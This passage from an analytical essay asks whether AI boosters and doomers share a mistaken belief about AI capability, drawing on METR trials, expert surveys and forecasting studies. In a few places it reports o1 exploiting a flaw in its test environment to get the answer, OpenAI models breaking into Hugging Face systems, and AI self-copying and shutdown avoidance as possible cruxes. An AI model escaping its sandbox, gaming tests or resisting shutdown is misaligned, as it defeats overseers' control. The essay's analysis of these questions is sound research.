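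Many safety advocates don't share the labs' beliefs about what AI can do. Some doubt that today's products work as well as the companies say, and others doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. The best-known doomers do expect superintelligence, but they think the companies are wrong to believe they can control it.

The order of events also counts against the critics' explanation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated strategy for the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. Alexander also lists people who risked a lot of money to speak freely. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement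 not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he isn't trying to help OpenAI sell its products, but weaker evidence about where his forecast came from, since people who leave a company may still believe what their colleagues believed.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Some of the best-known evidence that people overrate AI products comes from an organisation that worries about AI catastrophe. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. She co-wrote *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that METR published in July, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they already helped to maintain.

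Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose another tool or none. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one job into several or by padding the code.

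Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they still thought it had cut it to 80. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted 61 minutes on average, and machine learning researchers predicted 62.

Becker and colleagues reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the programmers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge.

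In the paper, the researchers warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general, since it might help a great deal on a new project or in unfamiliar code. They had also seen early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a fix for these same projects, though without tests or documentation. They thought a real speed-up might come soon.

### What METR found later

They were probably right. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new recruits. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second.

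METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More programmers now refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Each task like that would have shown a 90 per cent time saving, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

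The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and critics who cite it as evidence about current AI are out of date. The gap between how much people thought AI sped them up and what METR measured may have persisted. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered how badly people had previously judged their own speed.

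Other people who worry about AI also discount what the companies say. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, put the actual share that September at about 40 per cent, and at 20 to 25 per cent for code that went into production. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei's prediction was early more than wrong, but at the time Mowshowitz advised readers to put less weight on Anthropic's projections. He still argued in the same essay that AGI within years rather than decades was a very real possibility.

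These advocates show that someone can fear AI without believing the labs' claims. But they don't refute the strong version of the thesis, because the belief that boosters and doomers share may be about future systems. METR measured how much AI helped programmers at a particular time, and someone disappointed by the tools of 2025 can still expect superintelligence in 2035.

### Taking Anthropic's word about Mythos

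Some safety advocates do repeat company claims rather trustingly. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that reduce global risks. He said that Anthropic's previous model could turn a Firefox bug into a working attack only 1 per cent of the time, but Mythos could do it 72 per cent of the time.

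A post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused him of treating advertising as fact. Anthropic had run the test on an imitation of Firefox without some of the browser's critical defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time. The post added that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to advertise a model that might not be ready.

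The post's author is a sceptic in a community with many doomers, rather than a doomer who rejects marketing. The author thinks AI might learn to do any task with a known solution without a superintelligence taking off, and that forecasts of a takeover need large extra assumptions. So the post supports the critics more than it counts against them, because it shows that one prominent person who worries about AI repeated a company's most impressive number without the conditions attached to it.

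Still, the 4.4 per cent also came from Anthropic, so Wiblin could have found the correction in the company's own results. That suggests selective reading on his part more than concealment by the company. One reader replied that the post was itself more critical of evidence that AI is powerful than of evidence that it isn't, and that publishing long accounts of a product's faults is an odd way to sell it to businesses.

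Wiblin was more careful later in the year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, he reviewed the year's evidence of faster progress point by point and found it less decisive than it first looked. Models still struggled with complicated real-world work. To measure this, he had to rely on odd experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

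### Danger from another kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks language models are the wrong thing to fear. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the chance of doom was 90 per cent (Liron and Byrnes, 2025, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*). Yet he expects language models to become "ever-more-amazing tools" (*My AGI safety research*, his 2025 end-of-year review), not a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself.

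He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than a language model. Nobody knows how it works, but he expects someone will eventually copy it or invent something similar. The resulting AI's makers will be able to switch it off and fix whatever goes wrong while it is weak, but once it is strong they will depend on its having good motives. He thinks its motives will be bad unless researchers first invent methods that don't yet exist.

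Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects this to happen with little warning. He thinks training such a system would take "frighteningly little" computing power, and that very little research would turn a version that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence. He isn't reassured that today's chatbots are usually cooperative, because he expects the dangerous system to work differently.

Byrnes once described his view as a belief that language models would plateau. In June 2026 he said he regretted the word but stood by the argument. He compared language models to chess engines, which get much better every couple of years but still aren't going to take over the world. He now says language models may keep improving at many things but will stay bad at other important ones, such as inventing a new kind of AI. This claim is easier to defend than a plateau but harder to test, because no amount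 of progress on a particular benchmark would refute it.

Thane Ruthenis is harsher about the companies. His March 2025 essay *A Bear Case* predicted a stream of announced breakthroughs that would turn out to be "80% hot air". He argued that the labs need hype to keep investment coming, and that they believe their own propaganda, which makes it sound authentic. He expected language models to become very useful tools. But he also expected someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and said that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

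Ruthenis also warned other doomers that they were being gullible. He said they badly want language models not to be AGI, so they try to avoid wishful thinking by leaning towards pessimistic interpretations, which makes them believe the companies' exaggerations. He therefore agrees with the critics that many doomers have fallen for the hype, but he still expects a later kind of AI to kill everyone.

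By September 2025 he was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI. In a comment under Mowshowitz's essay, he cited METR's results and said he had tried the models for mathematics and programming and found them worse than he expected. But he still put the chance that they would transform the world or kill everyone at about 20 per cent. He thought a huge collection of memorised tricks could imitate general intelligence well enough to be deadly. He doubted that companies had enough computing power for this, and said that governments should do much the same about AI either way.

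Some of Ruthenis's predictions have held up poorly. In March 2025 he wrote that AI agents broke down once a program became complex enough, but agents now work for days on very large programs. He also said that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. This falls short of solving all of mathematics, but it brings AI closer to the result that Ruthenis said might invalidate his other predictions.

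Even if Byrnes and Ruthenis are wrong about language models, their position shows that "AI is overhyped" can mean either that language models will fall short or that AI in general will. Two doomers could both put the chance of AI that outdoes people this century at 77.5 per cent for different reasons. One gives language models a 75 per cent chance of getting there and, if they fail, some other method a 10 per cent chance. The other gives language models 10 per cent and, if they fail, some other method 75 per cent. If both accept the doomer's last three figures from the worked example, both put the risk at about 29 per cent. If a critic then proved that language models will never get there, the first doomer's estimate would fall to about 4 per cent, but the second's would fall only to about 28.

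Byrnes and Ruthenis therefore refute the thesis if the shared mistake is about language models, but not if it is expecting superintelligence from any source. Their case would barely change if chatbots were shown to be less capable than the labs claim.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI on control

Yudkowsky and Soares reject another of the companies' claims. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody on Earth will die. They don't say when this will happen, or insist that the system will be a language model. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the course of events, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing the path of each molecule.

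Yudkowsky and Soares, like Clark, think engineers grow AI systems more than they design them, and they conclude that nobody can choose what a system ends up wanting. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody looking at early humans would have predicted a taste for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting something its makers never intended. They think this might show only once the AI had the power to get what it wanted, when its makers might have no chance to correct the mistake.

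They don't trust the companies' plans for avoiding this. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do the work of aligning AI, and that hearing this should be enough to make any sensible person panic. In the book, they call for an international ban strict enough to require monitoring anyone who has more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips.

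PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It also attacks AI companies' safety assurances. In June 2025 its supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, accusing the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised to publish.

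PauseAI's best answer to the charge that its warnings are marketing is that it asks governments for a treaty that would stop companies from training their next models, which are the products investors are paying for. The suspicion that Amodei wants rules to hold back his competitors doesn't apply to PauseAI either, because a halt to training would hurt the companies with the most advanced models at least as much as their rivals.

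A critic can answer that a warning may have effects nobody intended. If PauseAI persuades the public that AI could end the world, it may also persuade some investors that AI is worth a lot of money. That side effect is possible, but it wouldn't show that PauseAI took its beliefs from the companies.

Not all doomers believe whatever the companies tell them. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI reject the assurance that matters most to the boosters' case, that powerful AI can be controlled. But they fit premise 2 better than anyone else does, because they expect AI to become at least as powerful as Amodei predicts and disagree with him mostly about control.

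### What the critics can still argue

Bender said doomers think AI will be extremely powerful, and this is true of Byrnes, Ruthenis and Yudkowsky, whatever they think of today's products, such as ChatGPT. Byrnes goes further than Amodei in expecting a superintelligence to need very little computing power. A critic could fairly say that this belief is about an algorithm nobody has invented, so it can't be tested the way claims about existing products can. Byrnes can point to the brain as proof that such intelligence is possible, but the brain doesn't show that anyone will work out how to copy it, or how quickly a copy would surpass its makers.

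Critics can also object that doomers accept companies' damaging admissions about their models while distrusting their boasts. Yudkowsky and Soares's book retells a result that OpenAI published in 2024 about its model o1. OpenAI had given the model a hacking exercise, but the machine it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding system and used it to start the machine and make it print the answer. Wiblin likewise took Anthropic's results as a sign that Mythos could probably break out of any software box people built for it. The forum post replied that the same skill should help people build better boxes, as Anthropic had argued.

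In Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, says that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should take them seriously when they say their technology is dangerous. If nothing the companies say is trustworthy, though, their warnings can't be evidence of danger. Greer isn't a typical doomer, as her group mostly campaigns against surveillance and the use of AI in war.

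The usual defence of believing a company's confessions over its advertising is that an admission against one's own interest deserves more trust than a boast. Courts and historians reason this way. Critics argue that warnings of danger help sell AI, so they don't accept that a frightening result is against the company's interest. Jacobin observes that years of warnings about extinction haven't hurt business. Arguing about motives won't settle this, because each side's account of them can explain the same press release.

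Results are more credible when someone outside the company can check them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face had its own records. METR can run its own tests, and it published its first programming trial even though the results made AI look weak. An experiment that only Anthropic has run, on a model that only Anthropic can use, deserves more caution, and doomers who rely on it should be as skeptical of it as they are of Anthropic's sales figures.

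Yudkowsky's forecast still stands after that discount, because he was making it before there were chatbots to advertise. The strong version of the thesis therefore holds for him and Amodei if their shared forecast of superintelligence is exaggerated. It doesn't apply to a booster such as Ng, who expects AI to be enormously useful but thinks AGI is overhyped.

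## What surveys and studies of arguments show

Quotations from Andreessen or Yudkowsky don't show how common their combinations of beliefs are. Researchers have looked for broader patterns by surveying AI experts, analysing what podcast guests say about AI, and having people who disagree about the risk debate it for two months. They found disagreement about capability as well as control, and the balance between the two depended on whom they studied.

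### A survey of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded, about 10 per cent, rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

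The answers fell into two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Andreessen would fit the first pattern very closely, and Yudkowsky the second.

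The table gives the average answer in each professional group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
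| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers were far more doubtful than people in industry that humans can always turn AI off, and somewhat more doubtful that AI will be a tool without goals. But the two groups also disagreed about capability. Safety researchers scored more than a point higher on whether existing methods can produce AGI, and people in industry scored lowest of any group. If people in industry resemble boosters, this counts against the shared-error thesis.

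But someone can doubt existing methods and still expect AGI. LeCun and Byrnes would both disagree with the survey's statement about existing methods, yet both expect machines to surpass people eventually. Field left that statement out of the two patterns because answers to it were less closely related to answers to the others.

The groups hardly differed on whether AI will develop self-preservation drives. People in industry leaned towards agreeing both that it will and that AI will have no goals or drives of its own, which suggests that some of them read the statements loosely.

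All these comparisons depend on very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, or about ten people, and their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's study. The gap over turning AI off is so wide that it probably isn't due to chance, but the exact figures could easily differ in another sample.

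Field thinks many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else.

This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks exaggerated was only −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Field also gave each respondent a short article or extract to read, in some cases one by Russell about alignment, and their opinions barely changed.

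The survey had no question about how much good AI would do, so its results don't show who the boosters are. The closest question was about when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. So people who want AGI soon seem more confident that AI can be controlled.

Disagreement about capability was easier to see in later interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. On this question, many of the people building AI side with the doomers, as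 the statements of Amodei and Altman would suggest.

### Arguments from a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies arguments instead of opinions. It uses almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, including long interviews with many of the best-known boosters and doomers.

Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude each carried out every step separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones the argument needed. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that a permanent guarantee of safety would require hugely complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years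 or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. In 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs, they judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

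The models then looked for the premises that conflicted. If resolving one conflict would also resolve another, they counted the second as a consequence of the first. Koçak and colleagues use the term "root disagreements" for conflicts that don't depend on any other, and sort them by the type of claim in dispute.

| Type of claim | What it is about | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
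|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | What is or was true | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a word means | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Optimists and pessimists cite many facts but disagree about facts much less often than about causes and forecasts. They also seldom disagree about values, so disputes like the one between Page and Musk over whether digital life should replace humanity appear to be uncommon.

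The categories "causal" and "forecast" don't correspond to control and capability. "Companies will keep AI away from the internet" is a forecast about control, and "more computing power makes models more intelligent" is a causal claim about capability. The 40.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much of the dispute is about control.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the question they address, which is more helpful. Of the optimists' arguments, 21 were about how quickly AI could become decisively powerful, 29 were about whether people can design its motives and control it, and 12 were that the danger is human misuse. The most common, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Five speakers made six arguments like Andreessen's, that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is a product of human design, not evolution.

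Those two groups are optimistic for different reasons. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off can be optimistic about avoiding extinction without expecting much good from AI. By this standard, Bender would be an optimist, though she is not a booster. So the study doesn't show how many people promise abundance from powerful AI and also expect to control it.

The pessimists' arguments are easier to classify. The most common, which appeared 14 times among 12 speakers, was that AI will become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that have no place for them. In another ten arguments, self-improving AI escapes human control. All of these arguments fit premise 2 of the shared-error thesis because they depend on AI becoming very powerful, but they also depend on claims about goals or control.

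People who share an expectation about AI don't always clash over extinction, or even over danger in general. Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to employment and found that only 36.9 per cent of the optimist–pessimist pairs conflicted, compared with 82.0 per cent for existential risk. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both said that automation would displace workers, but they disagreed over whether the gains would spread widely and whether governments needed to act.

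Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the extraction, but the students worked from the models' summaries and didn't check the later comparison of pairs, which produced the percentages. The number of pairs also makes the study look bigger than it is, because the pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and causal claims still accounted for clearly more of the disagreement than their share of premises would predict.

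### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The comparison between LeCun and Yampolskiy shows the method at its best and how it can mislead. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. The models compared separate interviews that each gave Fridman in 2024; the two never debated each other on the podcast.

LeCun concluded that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than an engineer can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between their arguments and identified three as roots:

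- a forecast about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- a causal claim about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before a failure became irreversible;
- a factual claim about whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

They treated the other four disagreements as consequences of the first. For example, LeCun thinks engineers can build obedience into AI, as he has said elsewhere, while Yampolskiy says no test can prove a system that rewrites itself will stay obedient. LeCun also expects better AI to be safer, as he says better jet engines are.

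Both men consider extinction unacceptable, and they mostly agree about what AI can do today. Both also expect superintelligence, though LeCun expects it to arrive in small steps. So they closely resemble the imaginary booster and doomer in the worked example, who agree only about capability.

However, the two conclusions don't really conflict. An airline can't guarantee that none of its planes will ever crash, but it can manage the risk well enough that people are happy to fly. Similarly, one person could believe both that the risk from AI is manageable and that a permanent guarantee of safety is impossible. The models were supposed to exclude pairs of conclusions that one person could hold together.

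The disagreement about speed doesn't fully explain the clash over obedience either. Yampolskiy's premise is that AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will interact with malicious people, all of which could happen gradually. Even if LeCun persuaded him that it would take 50 years, Yampolskiy could still say that no test can prove a self-modifying system safe.

They do disagree about whether people would survive the first serious failure. The jet engines in LeCun's example became safe because engineers spent decades refining them and could build another after one failed. Yampolskiy thinks there might be no second attempt with a superintelligence. This disagreement is about recovery, the last column in the worked example, and it accounts for the two remaining roots.

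Koçak and colleagues also compared Andreessen with Yudkowsky, the study's closest match to a direct contest between a booster and a doomer. The models identified two sources of their disagreement. First, Andreessen said the case for extinction makes no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. Second, Andreessen called the case self-contradictory because the AI in it would be clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it. Pinker makes much the same objection.

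Neither root is directly about what AI will be able to do or whether people will control it. Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". Andreessen could accept all of Amodei's capability forecasts and still refuse to worry until somebody showed him a test.

### Two months of argument between forecasters

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people on opposing sides of the AI risk debate work together, to try to rule out misunderstanding as the reason they disagreed. They ran the experiment for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

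Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants included AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

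Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this small convergence had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

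The two groups barely disagreed about one important measure of capability. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. Yet the worried group's estimate of the risk was about 170 times as high as the sceptics', a gap that their shared expectation of powerful AI does not explain.

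They did disagree about what would happen beyond that level. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to go far beyond people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for it, and how well society will respond. The first is about capability and timing, the second is about agency, and the fourth is mostly about control. The third depends on both the AI's abilities and how hard it is to reach people in remote places, so it doesn't fit entirely on either side of the distinction.

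The researchers also looked for cruxes, which they defined as questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7 per cent. Whether the event happens is a fairly good crux for her, but it may not change a sceptic's estimate.

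Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might bring the two groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry less if years of progress went by without it. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

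Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were even less useful as cruxes, so the next benchmark result is unlikely to settle the argument. The worried group mainly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help people make lethal weapons. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, so social influence may also explain some of the disagreement.

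The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group often started from the fact that when people spread across the world, many large animals died out. One reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested that worried people rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can point out that what they predict has never happened before. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

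The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a severe decline in well-being. The worried group put the risk at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. At least on these measures, much of their disagreement about this century was about when AI would do harm rather than whether it would.

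The researchers chose the sceptics because they gave low estimates of extinction risk and explained them well, not because they promised abundance or wanted to build AI quickly. Their views therefore can't be treated as those of boosters. Some sceptics were quite worried, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sample was tiny, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the participants in the worried group.

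The two groups' forecasting records don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all resolved by mid-2025.

### Surveys that hold capability fixed

Newer surveys make it easier to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about danger. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Every respondent's median date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, but their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

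People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation. The link would probably be stronger in a survey that included people who expect AGI in 2090 or never. Among people who already take AGI seriously, though, the date someone expects it predicts very little about how dangerous they think it is. The organisers had also invited people concerned about existential risk, so the median estimate of 25 per cent can't be generalised to AI experts.

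A better test is to ask people what would happen if AI reached a given level. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June, when forecasters considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

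The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow world and 10 per cent in the rapid one. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on the level of AI in 2030, but the median expert thinks a catastrophe is unlikely even in the rapid world. Yudkowsky expects AI at least that powerful and gives a worse outcome a probability of over 95 per cent. Their disagreement can't be mainly about whether such AI is possible, because the median expert's 10 per cent estimate assumes that it will exist.

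AI progress could be slow until 2030 and then speed up, leaving 70 years for something to go wrong, so the 2 per cent isn't an estimate of the risk if AI never becomes powerful. The 10 per cent may include people using AI to kill others, which needn't involve losing control of the AI.

A few weeks later, the panel answered questions about AI's benefits in the same two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of American life expectancy in 2100 as 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, compared with 79 now. The median expert also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

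These answers are the best evidence for premise 3 of the shared-error thesis, that the promise and the warning both depend on how capable AI becomes. If a critic persuaded this panel that progress would be slow, its median forecast of the gain in life expectancy would fall from 16 years to 6, and its forecast of the risk would fall from 10 per cent to 2. Both would still be above zero, although some of the remaining gain would presumably come from ordinary medicine.

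Experts also disagree about capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 per cent. Events can settle such a dispute, but the 2023 experiment suggests that settling it may not bring estimates of the danger much closer together.

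Many experts expect great benefits from AI while taking the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that 57.5 per cent of experts predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

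The panel reports its headline figures for experts, superforecasters and the public, not for people who want to build AI quickly and people who want to stop it. To test the shared-error thesis properly, a survey would need to ask each person what AI will be able to do, how much good it will bring, whether people will control it, and how fast companies should build it. Researchers could then use the last answer to identify boosters and doomers, and compare the two groups' answers to the other three questions.

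## Whether the two sides differ only on timing

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, the sceptics and the worried group made very different forecasts for this century but fairly similar ones for the next thousand years. Boosters and doomers may therefore expect the same systems and dangers, and disagree only about when these will arrive (the timing hypothesis).

If the two sides differed only on timing, they would put the same figures in the worked example's columns for goals, control and recovery. Only their figures for capability would differ, because that column gives the chance that AI outperforms people within a fixed period. The gap might be enormous over ten years, but it would close over a long enough period.

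Weinberg, in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, treats two publications from April 2025 as differing only on timing. They are *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Weinberg's reading, the first expects runaway AI in about 2027 and the second in about 2045. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast runaway AI for 2045 or any other year. They expect people and organisations to adopt AI over decades and to stay in control of it.

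People may also have different events in mind when they talk about timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the development of a particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Someone who thinks AI will be safe can give a date for the first of these three but not for the other two.

### The same-date test

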